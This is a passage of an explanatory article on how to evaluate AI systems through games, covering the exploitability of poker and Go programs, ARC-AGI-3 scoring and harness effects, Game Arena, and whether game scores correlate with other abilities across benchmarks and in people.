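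Local best response needs access to the poker program's strategy. After each of the program's actions, it calculates how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then picks the action that would win the most if both players only checked or called from then on. A better opponent could win more, so the result is a lower limit on exploitability.

Strong programs of the time, including leading entrants in the annual computer poker competition, lost more than three big blinds per hand to this simple opponent, over four times as much as a player who always folds. Their competition results did not reveal this weakness because none of their opponents played that way. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) then ran the same test on their program DeepStack, which beat the simple opponent. That rules out the simple weaknesses this opponent can find, but a stronger one might find others.

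To measure a program's exploitability, a judge needs a person or another program to search for its weaknesses. The searcher should play a fixed copy of the program many times, ideally with access to its internal workings, and the judge should report both the result and the effort spent. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one means little if the search was brief or the attacker could see only the program's moves. After any repair, the search has to start again with a new attacker, because doing well against the old attackers, as KataGo's defenders did, doesn't show that a program can resist new ones.

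### When average strength is enough

Many uses of a game program don't involve an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. A Go student who wants KataGo to review games against other amateurs needs it to judge ordinary positions well, which it does. Ring-shaped groups seldom come up unless a player aims for them. A chess player preparing for a tournament can also ignore how Stockfish would do against a perfect player. For these uses, results against a wide range of ordinary opponents are the right evidence, and a low score against a specially trained attacker is nearly irrelevant.

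Past scores are less reliable when someone gains by finding a weakness. A poker program that plays for money will meet opponents who study its past hands and can choose when to play and for how much, so its average winnings against earlier opponents are a poor guide to its future winnings. An attack also becomes much easier once one person has found it. Wang and colleagues needed a large amount of computing power to discover the ring attack, which Pelrine could then learn just by studying the games.

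## Choosing the games and the test conditions for language models

Programmers built Stockfish and KataGo to play one game each, so testers don't have to choose a game for them. A language model can try any game that testers can present in words or pictures. Its results depend on which games the testers pick and on the harness, the software that shows the model the game, keeps its notes and carries out its moves.

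### Famous games and unfamiliar ones

Chess is a poor test of how a language model handles unfamiliar problems, because its training text probably includes huge numbers of recorded games, opening guides and commentary. A model that plays the first ten moves well may be remembering them. This hardly matters if the goal is only to measure how well the model plays chess, but it weakens any claim that the model can work out a problem it hasn't seen before.

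A model's memory of other games can also lower its score. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on puzzles they haven't seen before, studied 160 replays of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 playing games it had invented as tests. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the models kept mistaking these games for *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Breakout* and others, then wasted moves on rules that didn't apply.

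A model's result in one game is also weak evidence of how well it plays other games. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol met on Google's Game Arena, which model looked better depended on the game.

AI GameStore, a project to test machines on every game people could devise, began in February 2026 with 100 games. Its researchers took popular titles from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam and had language models write simplified versions, which people checked. Seven vision-language models then played the games briefly. On most of the games, even the best models scored less than 10% of the human average. They were weakest at games that required learning how the game's world worked, remembering things or planning ahead. Those models are now out of date, and a simplified version of a popular game may still resemble something in the training data.

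In general game playing, an older line of research, a program is given the rules of an arbitrary game in a formal language. A 2026 study used such games to test whether language models could list the legal moves and work out the next position. Accuracy fell when the models had to follow the game for more steps. The researchers also disguised some games by changing the words in the rules but not the logic, so a drop in accuracy on these games would suggest that the model had relied on recognising the original.

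### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games written for the test. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and presses a key, clicks on a square or undoes the last move. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. They banned letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide, or that one shape can be inside another. To check that two games differed, the designers tested whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones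 combine what the player has learned. After the first level, luck should almost never be enough, and the designers set the limit for random play at one success in 10,000 attempts at a level.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models over the internet on another 55, the semi-private set, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so scores on public and private games aren't interchangeable.

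To find out how well people play the games, ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco to play for 90 minutes. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each and no instructions. A game could go into the set only if at least two people finished it.

ARC Prize calls the ARC-AGI-3 games 100% solvable by humans, which doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one public game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Across all 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would have scored 48% under the rules for AI.

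### Scoring by the number of actions

Those rules compare the number of actions an AI system takes with the number a person needed:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

The human figure comes from the median player among those who finished the level, so for a hard level it may be based on only two players. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between moves.

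A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third counts three times as much, and so on, while an unfinished level scores zero. A fast level can make up for a slow one, but a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all the games. (The formula printed in the paper applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132% for a level, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's own announcement both give 115%.)

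Without squaring, a system that took twice as many actions as a person would get 50%. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this is too generous to systems that try things blindly, and squaring cuts it to 25%. The effect on a six-level game is large:

| Play | Score for the game |
|---|---|
| Finishes all six levels with the human number of actions | 100% |
| Finishes all six with 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| Finishes all six with twice as many | 25% |
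| Finishes all six with five times as many | 4% |
| Finishes the first three at the human pace, then gets stuck | 29% |
| Finishes only the first, with three times as many | 0.5% |

A player who gets stuck halfway can therefore outscore one who finishes the game slowly. That ranking makes sense for measuring how efficiently a system learns, but someone who wants the task completed would prefer the slow finisher. The last row shows that a model could finish the opening level of every game and still score under 1%.

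Squaring also makes progress look sudden. If a model already finishes every level, halving its number of actions quadruples its score, until that number gets close to the human figure. ARC Prize stops a model that takes more than five times as many actions as the median person on a level. This makes little difference to the score, because a model that finished so slowly would score less than 4% on that level.

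### An easier standard since April

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the human baseline came from the second-best of ten players and no level could score above 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April, ARC Prize switched the baseline to the median player and raised the limit to 115%. It had found that an unlucky early choice on one level made the best result impossible, and that one slow level kept a player below 100% overall even if they were far faster than the baseline on every other level.

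ARC Prize estimates the overall effect at about half a percentage point, but the effect on a single level can be much larger. For example, if the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 30, a model that takes 30 would have scored 44% under the old rule and now scores 100%. The change made a perfect score easier to get, but it came too early to explain the rise in scores after April.

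The launch scores are slightly uncertain too. The Decoder reported 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for xAI's Grok. The paper's April version gives them 0.40%, 0.20%, 0.50% and 0.10% respectively, which puts Opus in the lead. The new rule can only raise scores, so another change must have lowered GPT-5.4's, perhaps in the settings or the run. Every model scored below 1% in both sets of results, and the order at that level means very little.

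### From under 1% to 100%

By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games with ARC Prize's standard harness, and 99.9% on the same games with another harness, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI described the consequences in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

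OpenAI reran the test with two settings from its own products. One preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and the other, compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. With these settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as much text. The Provider Adapter uses the same two settings for Astra.

Later models have also scored close to 100% with an adapter. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* page with the GPT-6.2 Astra scores that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The standard scores for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

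| Released in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The results page doesn't label the harness. Its figures for the other recent models match their adapter scores, so Fable's 97.7% is probably an adapter score too.

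Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the two scores come from different harnesses and admits that TNW had also published the comparison. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

Another comparison failed because the two scores came from different sets of games. In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the harder semi-private ones. Even with an unchanged harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

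### What each harness tests

ARC Prize intends the standard harness to show how models compare when they all get the same minimal interface. Astra's score of 62.7% with this harness supports the claim that it can learn many unfamiliar games even when it has to write down whatever it will need later. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Astra's score of 99.9% with the adapter supports the claim that the model and those features together can learn new games of this kind at least as efficiently as the median person who finished them.

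The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the people in San Francisco could remember their thinking from one move to the next. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The score has a ceiling, so it can't show how large that advantage is.

The standard harness is appealing for comparing models because they all share it, but it lowers some models' scores more than others. Fable 5.2 scores about 17 points lower with it than with the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra 30 and Gemini 4 Argon 48. GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Fable with the adapter and much lower without it. The adapter scores would probably be more useful to a business choosing between the models if they weren't all so close to 100%.

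Neither score shows that a system has general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has this ability. The games have fixed goals and respond the same way every time, unlike most situations outside the games.

### Software written for the test

Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, argues that success at a game often depends on software made for that game. An experiment ARC Prize ran before the launch supports him. It hired researchers to build harnesses with access to only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that scores from harnesses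 built this way aren't a useful measure of general progress, since what works on familiar games may fail on new ones.

The 97.1% that Opus reached with the right strategy built into the software also shows that it could read the grid and send its moves correctly, so neither task had held it back.

High scores on the public games need particular caution because anyone can study these games. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report about 99% for Schema, a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test them against what happens and use the program to plan its moves. This is a sensible way to learn an unknown game, but the 99% combines results from two models. The harness first ran one model, then reran every game that scored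 below 80 with a second model and kept the better result.

A harness can affect the comparison even if it is also useful for other tasks. François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI-3, distinguishes harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, from general settings that every customer can use. The Decoder reports that he accepts general settings, even though they differ between providers, as long as testers publish them along with the cost. This distinction seems reasonable, because a customer with a different task can use the same settings but gets little from a strategy written for coloured grids.

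Specialised systems can score highly without using one of the leading general models. Entries in ARC Prize's competition have to run offline, so they can't call a commercial model, but the winning team still scored 72.56%, according to Faisal. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the standard harness, although the two aren't directly comparable because the competition uses different private games.

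### Practice on similar puzzles

Keeping the games secret prevents a model from memorising the solutions, but it can still practise on similar games. A developer can have a model generate thousands of puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful attempts. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with ARC Prize's two earlier tests, in which the solver works out how to transform a grid of numbered squares. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had evidently seen many such puzzles, because in one test it referred to the numbers by the colours ARC puzzles use, such as green for 3, although its instructions mentioned neither the colours nor the test's name.

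ARC-AGI-3's format has been public since a preview in summer 2025, so recent models could have had similar practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with practice on this kind of game, although they can't show what Anthropic trained on. ARC Prize credits the gain to stronger logical reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

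Testing a commercial model can expose the games, because the model runs on its developer's computers and the developer receives every position. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to test that model when Anthropic insisted on keeping the data sent to it. The fully private games avoid this risk but can't be used with models available only online.

Astra's result is still informative, because even a model with plenty of practice on such puzzles had to work out the rules of 55 games it probably hadn't seen. But the result may be better evidence of how Astra handles new puzzles in the same style than of how it handles unfamiliar problems in general. Testing it on a separate set of games in a different style would help to check this.

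### Chess, poker and Werewolf on Game Arena

Game Arena, run by Google's data-science site Kaggle, instead has models play one another at well-known games. A stronger model therefore makes the test harder for the others, while the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 doesn't depend on how good other models are.

In the chess exhibition that opened the platform in August 2025, models received the position as text, without a chess engine or a list of legal moves. A model that gave an illegal move had three more attempts before it forfeited the game. Kimi K2 forfeited all four of its games against OpenAI's o3 this way. The result shows that Kimi K2 couldn't reliably follow the rules under those conditions, but it is poor evidence of how well o3 plays chess.

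Poker matches have two players and use duplicated hands. In Werewolf, players talk in ordinary language, and the villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. Game Arena turns the results of each game into ratings.

Google presents chess as a test of strategic planning, poker as a test of handling risk and uncertainty, and Werewolf as a test of communication and spotting deception. A person plausibly needs these abilities to play well, but a language model might manage without some of them, for example by following memorised poker advice instead of weighing the risk in each hand. Ratings alone therefore can't confirm that models win by using these abilities.

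### Details to publish with a score

A score for a language model is hard to interpret without the following details.

- The harness. Testers should publish its code and instructions, describe what the model can remember between moves, and state whether anyone designed it with knowledge of the games.
- Tools. In a separate test, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built programs to solve a maze, handle combat and predict the paths of moving guards. The people in the human study had no such help, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.
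- Reasoning effort. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on the low setting and 62.7% on the maximum, but 35.2% with reasoning switched off. With the adapter, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only on the high setting, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes, so its 30.2% may not be the best it could do. Reporting only the best of several settings also favours a lucky run.
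- Cost. Astra's 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, compared with about $13 per attempted game for a human tester, before bonuses. By November, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% for about $27 a game. More effort doesn't always cost more: with the standard harness, Astra's maximum setting cost $26,098 and its low setting $38,166.
- The number of games and attempts. With 55 games and an average of 62.7%, the margin of error from the choice of games could be as large as 13 points either way. Publishing the score for each game lets readers calculate the actual margin, and compare two models game by game.
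- Illegal moves. Readers need to know how many there were, whether the model saw a list of legal moves, how many retries it had and how many games it forfeited. Results with and without the forfeited games answer different questions.
- Prior exposure. Testers should state when the games and their format became public, whether the developer could have seen the test games, and what the developer discloses about training on similar ones. A second score on newly written games would be better evidence than the developer's assurance.

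## Testing whether game scores go with other abilities

To check Google's claim that chess tests strategic planning, researchers need scores from other tests. If the claim is right, models that do well at chess should also do well at planning delivery routes, and chess scores should correlate less with scores on a spelling test. Psychologists call the first kind of evidence convergent and the second discriminant. Both are necessary, because game scores that correlate equally with every other test may only reflect a model's overall ability.

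People who design benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to score AI models, often neglect questions like this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts. The reviewers found recurring problems in what the benchmarks set out to measure, in their tasks and in their scoring, all of which weaken the conclusions people draw. Bean and colleagues give designers eight recommendations for making those conclusions more valid.

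### Six games and 20 other benchmarks

One game benchmark, *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), includes a test of whether game scores go with other abilities. It covers 13 models and six games. Four are grid puzzles: *Tetris*, *2048*, *Candy Crush* and *Sokoban*, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The others are *Super Mario Bros.* and *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom drama in which the player looks for contradictions in testimony.

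The harness has three modules that testers can switch on or off. One turns the screen image into text, one keeps recent moves and lessons from past mistakes, and one lets the model reason at length before it moves. Without the harness, seven of the ten models that could play from images scored zero on *Sokoban*, and scores that are mostly zero can't correlate closely with scores on other tests. However, OpenAI's o3 wrote the lessons for all the models, so their scores with the harness partly reflect o3's ability.

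An earlier version of the paper, *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025), gives the full analysis, which covers only eight of the 13 models. Hu and colleagues compared these eight on 20 benchmarks of knowledge, physics, mathematics, coding, vision, language and puzzles. They used rank correlation to measure how similarly two tests order the models, and factor analysis to look for a few hidden abilities that could account for all the scores. They also predicted each game's ranking from a weighted sum of the models' results in five subjects.

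| Game | Correlated most with | Hidden abilities | Subjects with the most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban* | Mathematics, coding | Puzzles, physical reasoning | Coding, mathematics |
| *Tetris* | Pattern puzzles | Puzzles | Coding, mathematics |
| *2048* | Pattern puzzles | Puzzles | Mathematics |
| *Candy Crush* | Coding | Coding, puzzles | Physics |
| *Ace Attorney* | Language | Language, knowledge | Language |

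Hu and colleagues left *Super Mario Bros.* out of the main correlations because its scores varied too much between runs. The correlations and the weighted sum give similar results for *Ace Attorney* but different ones for *Candy Crush*, where physics has the largest weight in the sum but coding has the strongest correlation with game scores.

Even the link between *Ace Attorney* and language may partly reflect memorization, because fans have published the game's script online. Across six models, game score had a correlation of 0.87 with how closely a model could reproduce the script. Hu and colleagues then changed the names, reworded the text and told the models to reason from the evidence. The correlation fell to 0.62, which was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that it had disappeared. But with only six models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere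 from −0.39 to 0.95, so memorization may still have helped.

### How little a few models can establish

The usual way to find the margin of error of a correlation *r* is to convert it to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)). With *n* models, *z* has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). For a correlation of 0.6 among 13 models, *z* is 0.69 with a 95% margin of 0.62, which converts back to a correlation between 0.07 and 0.87.

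| Number of models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.18 to 0.92 |
| 13 | 0.07 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.50 to 0.68 |

The intervals for rank correlations are slightly wider. With the eight models that Hu and colleagues used, a correlation of 0.6 doesn't rule out a negative relationship.

Comparing each of the five games with each of the 20 benchmarks also produced 100 correlations. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. About five of the 100 would pass that test on average even if game scores were unrelated to benchmark scores.

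The weighted sums have a similar problem, because they use five subjects to predict the order of eight models. With freely chosen weights, five columns of random numbers would on average produce predictions that correlate at about 0.85 with any ranking of eight models. The reported correlations for four of the games are between 0.82 and 0.93, while the predictions for *2048* and *Super Mario Bros.* were poor. None of the reported weights is negative, which makes a chance fit less likely, but the good fits are still much weaker evidence than they seem.

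The choice of models matters too. Five of the eight are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. With the harness, all five scored above zero on *Sokoban*, while the other three models scored zero. If two tests each ranked those five models above the other three but ordered the models within each group at random, the tests' rank correlation would average 0.71. The agreement between *Sokoban* and mathematics may therefore show only that reasoning models are better at both.

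The published scores for all 13 models allow a better check, which is to compare the games with each other. With the harness, *Sokoban* has a rank correlation of 0.86 with *Tetris* and 0.55 with *Ace Attorney*. Without the four models that don't reason at length, the correlations are 0.81 and 0.43. These results would make sense if the two grid puzzles share an ability that the courtroom game needs less. But the intervals for all 13 models, 0.57 to 0.96 and 0.00 to 0.85, overlap too much to confirm this.

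### Newer models are better at almost everything

Adding more models usually means adding older ones, which can make a correlation misleading. Newer models tend to be better at both games and coding, so the two sets of scores would correlate even if the abilities had nothing in common. In the same way, children with bigger feet read better in a primary school, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons.

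Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Its summary of the same analysis, which covers 15 benchmarks, reports a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same subject and 0.68 for pairs in different subjects. The convergent evidence is strong because benchmarks in the same subject correlate highly, but the discriminant evidence is weak because benchmarks in different subjects correlate almost as highly. A correlation of 0.7 between a game and a planning test is therefore no better than what is typical for two benchmarks in different subjects.

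Epoch warns that release dates inflate these figures. One of its benchmarks, which measures how long a software task a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the newer of those two would score higher on almost any test.

A partial correlation removes the effect of release date. If *x* is the game score, *y* the other test and *t* the release date, it is:

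adjusted correlation = (*r*xy − *r*xt × *r*yt) / √((1 − *r*xt²)(1 − *r*yt²))

Suppose scores on a game and a coding test both have a correlation of 0.8 with release date. That alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between them. If the observed correlation is 0.73, the correlation after adjusting for release date is (0.73 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.25. The 95% interval around that figure would exclude zero only with about 63 models or more.

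The adjustment matters less when the models are close in age. The 13 models in lmgame-Bench date from September 2024 to May 2025. Their ranks on *Sokoban* and *Tetris* each correlate at about 0.5 with release date, and adjusting for it lowers the correlation between the two games only from 0.86 to about 0.8. The correlation between *Sokoban* and *Ace Attorney* falls from 0.55 to about 0.4. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other is a simpler precaution, but it leaves fewer models and a narrower range of ability, and a narrow range can hide a real relationship.

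Model size is another shared cause of scores on different tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) studied models on a public leaderboard, using 19 tasks that included logic puzzles, film recommendations and jokes. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model). So size accounted for some of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remained. This adjustment is rarely possible for the leading commercial models, because their developers seldom publish their sizes.

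Kearns's factor analysis also found one dominant ability behind 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. He considers it largely a proxy for size. His own model adjusts for size and lets scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. In that model, the dominant ability splits into three that account for 41%, 36% and 14%. A version with the curve but no adjustment for size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have done more than the adjustment to break up the dominant ability. AI ability can therefore look more or less general depending on the scale, just as a chess trend can change shape.

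Other researchers also disagree about the number of abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch uses the agreement between benchmarks to give each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

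score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. This method can compare two models that never took the same test, provided other models' scores link their tests, just as Elo can compare two players who never played each other.

The formula has the same curve as Elo's, and it becomes the Elo formula exactly if *C* is a player's rating, *D* is the opponent's rating and *α* is (ln 10)/400. Each benchmark takes the place of an opponent, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues compare this with chess websites that rate puzzles as well as players.

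Elo uses one slope for every game, while the index fits a separate slope to each benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Models at 130, 150 and 170 on the index should then score 12%, 50% and 88%. With a slope of 0.2, they should score 2%, 50% and 98%. The steeper benchmark therefore separates models near 150 well but barely separates a model at 170 from one at 180.

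Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the same idea to individual mathematics problems. *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also applies it to individual test items, treating each item as a model's opponent and keeping the slope used in chess ratings. On its scale, the image-recognition program AlexNet (2012) is rated 1586 and ConvNeXt-Large (2022) is rated 2035. ConvNeXt-Large has an even chance of correctly labelling a photograph rated 2035, while AlexNet has a 7% chance.

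Like Elo, the index has no true zero and no maximum. Epoch AI set the scale by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Inputs must be scores between 0 and 100%, so Epoch leaves out Elo-style leaderboards. A model's chess rating can't go into the index, but the percentage of chess puzzles it solves can.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully describes a model. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding test and worse on a test that used images.

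### Games inside the index

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the index's data statistically and found one component that captures about half of the variation between models. Every benchmark has a positive weight in this component, so a model that is high on it tends to do well on all of them. BALROG, a set of games for language models, has a weight of 0.27, close to the 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions. BALROG scores therefore go with other abilities about as well as scores on ordinary benchmarks do.

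Another game test is the Factorio Learning Environment, in which models build automated factories in the video game *Factorio*. It isn't among the tests with the most weight in the main component, but it has a large weight in a second, much smaller component, along with tests in which models operate computers. Claude models have most of the top scores on that component, and they tend to be good at long practical tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The second component is only borderline statistically significant, but it is a reason not to treat games as one kind of test.

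Correlating a game's scores with Epoch AI's whole index is a flawed check because the index already includes games. Its 59 inputs include BALROG, *Chess Puzzles*, *Mystery Game Puzzles* and a test based on the card game *Earthborne Rangers*. Epoch found that the index has a median correlation of 0.90 with its input benchmarks, but this figure is partly circular because the index is calculated from them.

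A game that is included in an index correlates with it partly because it is part of it, and this effect is larger when the index has fewer other tests. In a plain average of 15 tests, a game unrelated to the other 14 would still have a correlation of 0.08 with the average if those 14 correlated at 0.73 with one another. With only four tests, the correlation would be 0.35. Epoch's index is more complicated than an average, but it accepts models with as few as four scores. Refitting the index without any games before comparing it with game scores would remove the circularity.

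A correlation between game scores and an index that excludes games wouldn't show why they go together. Epoch describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve them all at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

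In the deep world, a model's progress at chess is evidence of progress at tasks that nobody has tested. In the contingent world, it is evidence only that the developer has been improving many things, so we can infer little from it about a task the developer has ignored. Epoch considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. It suggests finding an unusual test that no model has trained on and checking whether the results correlate with the main component. A newly invented game could be such a test, though outsiders can't be sure what a model was trained on.

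### Good at chess and little else

Stockfish is the obvious example of a system that scores highly at a game but lacks other abilities. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 new positions, each with one best move according to Stockfish, so Stockfish itself would score about 100% under the same settings. But it can only play chess, so it couldn't get the four scores that a model needs to enter the index. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index value even if it is very capable in its own field.

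Language models can be specialised too, even when nobody intended it. In 2023 OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues text instead of holding a conversation, played chess better than models that were stronger at most other tasks. Using chess to rank that year's models by general ability would have placed it far too high.

A few exceptions don't refute a correlation, because even a correlation of 0.7 leaves about one pair of systems in four in the wrong order. But they can show which systems to leave out. A correlation found among general-purpose models doesn't apply to a chess engine, and it is doubtful for a language model trained heavily on chess.

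Epoch's puzzles were still hard for language models in December 2025, when none of the leading ones solved 40%. Five human players later tried 20 puzzles each:

| Player's rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% |
| 2265 | 50% |
| 2035 | 75% |
| 2000 (online rating) | 40% |
| 1700 | 47% |

The player rated 2035 did as well as the one rated 2400 and better than the one rated 2265. This could easily be luck, because a score of 75% on 20 puzzles has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. A puzzle also tests just one move, in a position where a single move stands out, while a game requires dozens of sound moves in a row, and a language model has to keep track of the board and avoid illegal moves as well. A model's puzzle score therefore can't be converted into a chess rating without testing the model in games.

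### Chess skill and intelligence in people

The idea that chess measures intelligence comes from watching people play, and researchers have measured how chess skill relates to cognitive ability in people. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of earlier studies. According to Medical Xpress (2016), the researchers reviewed nearly 2,300 articles and found 19 suitable studies with about 1,800 participants.

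Chess skill had a correlation of 0.24 with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The correlations with short-term memory, processing speed and acquired knowledge were almost the same, between 0.22 and 0.25. (In 2018 Burgoyne and colleagues published a correction that changed how they handled studies with several measures of the same people, so the figures are approximate.)

Intelligence therefore goes with chess skill, but weakly. If both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.24 means that the better of two players picked at random is also the better reasoner 58% of the time. Among players with official rankings, Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14, which lowers this to about 54%. This may be partly because ranked players are more alike in skill, and a narrow range weakens a correlation. AI benchmarks often compare models released years apart, and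 the wider range of ability strengthens correlations.

In humans, chess skill correlated at 0.35 with numerical ability but at only 0.13 with visuospatial ability, the skill of picturing and manipulating shapes. These results give little support to one of Epoch's reasons for using chess puzzles, which is that they plausibly measure spatial reasoning, though that may still be true for language models.

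Even if game scores correlate strongly with other abilities in people, they may not in machines. People learn chess with similar brains and limited time, so those who reason well or remember more can get further with the same practice. A chess engine gains rating points from a faster processor without getting better at anything else. A language model may rely on remembered games where a human would have to think. Kearns adds that the statistical models psychologists use for human abilities don't account for size, because people have nothing that corresponds to an AI model's number of parameters.

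Correlations between human abilities are also fairly stable, since people don't change much from one year to the next. AI developers, however, can change their training data with every release. If a developer adds millions of chess games to its next model's training, that model's chess may improve while its other abilities stay the same. Predictions based on the correlation in earlier models would overestimate those other abilities.

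## Testing whether skill learned in games carries over

Researchers can check whether training on a game changes a model's other abilities by training one copy on the game, leaving another unchanged, and giving both the same tests outside the game.

People who say that game skill "generalises" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| A system that trains on a game gets better at other tasks | Train copies of one model on the game and on something else, then give them the same outside tests |
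| A training method developed for games works on other problems | Apply the method to a new problem, compare it with rival methods, and remove its parts one at a time |
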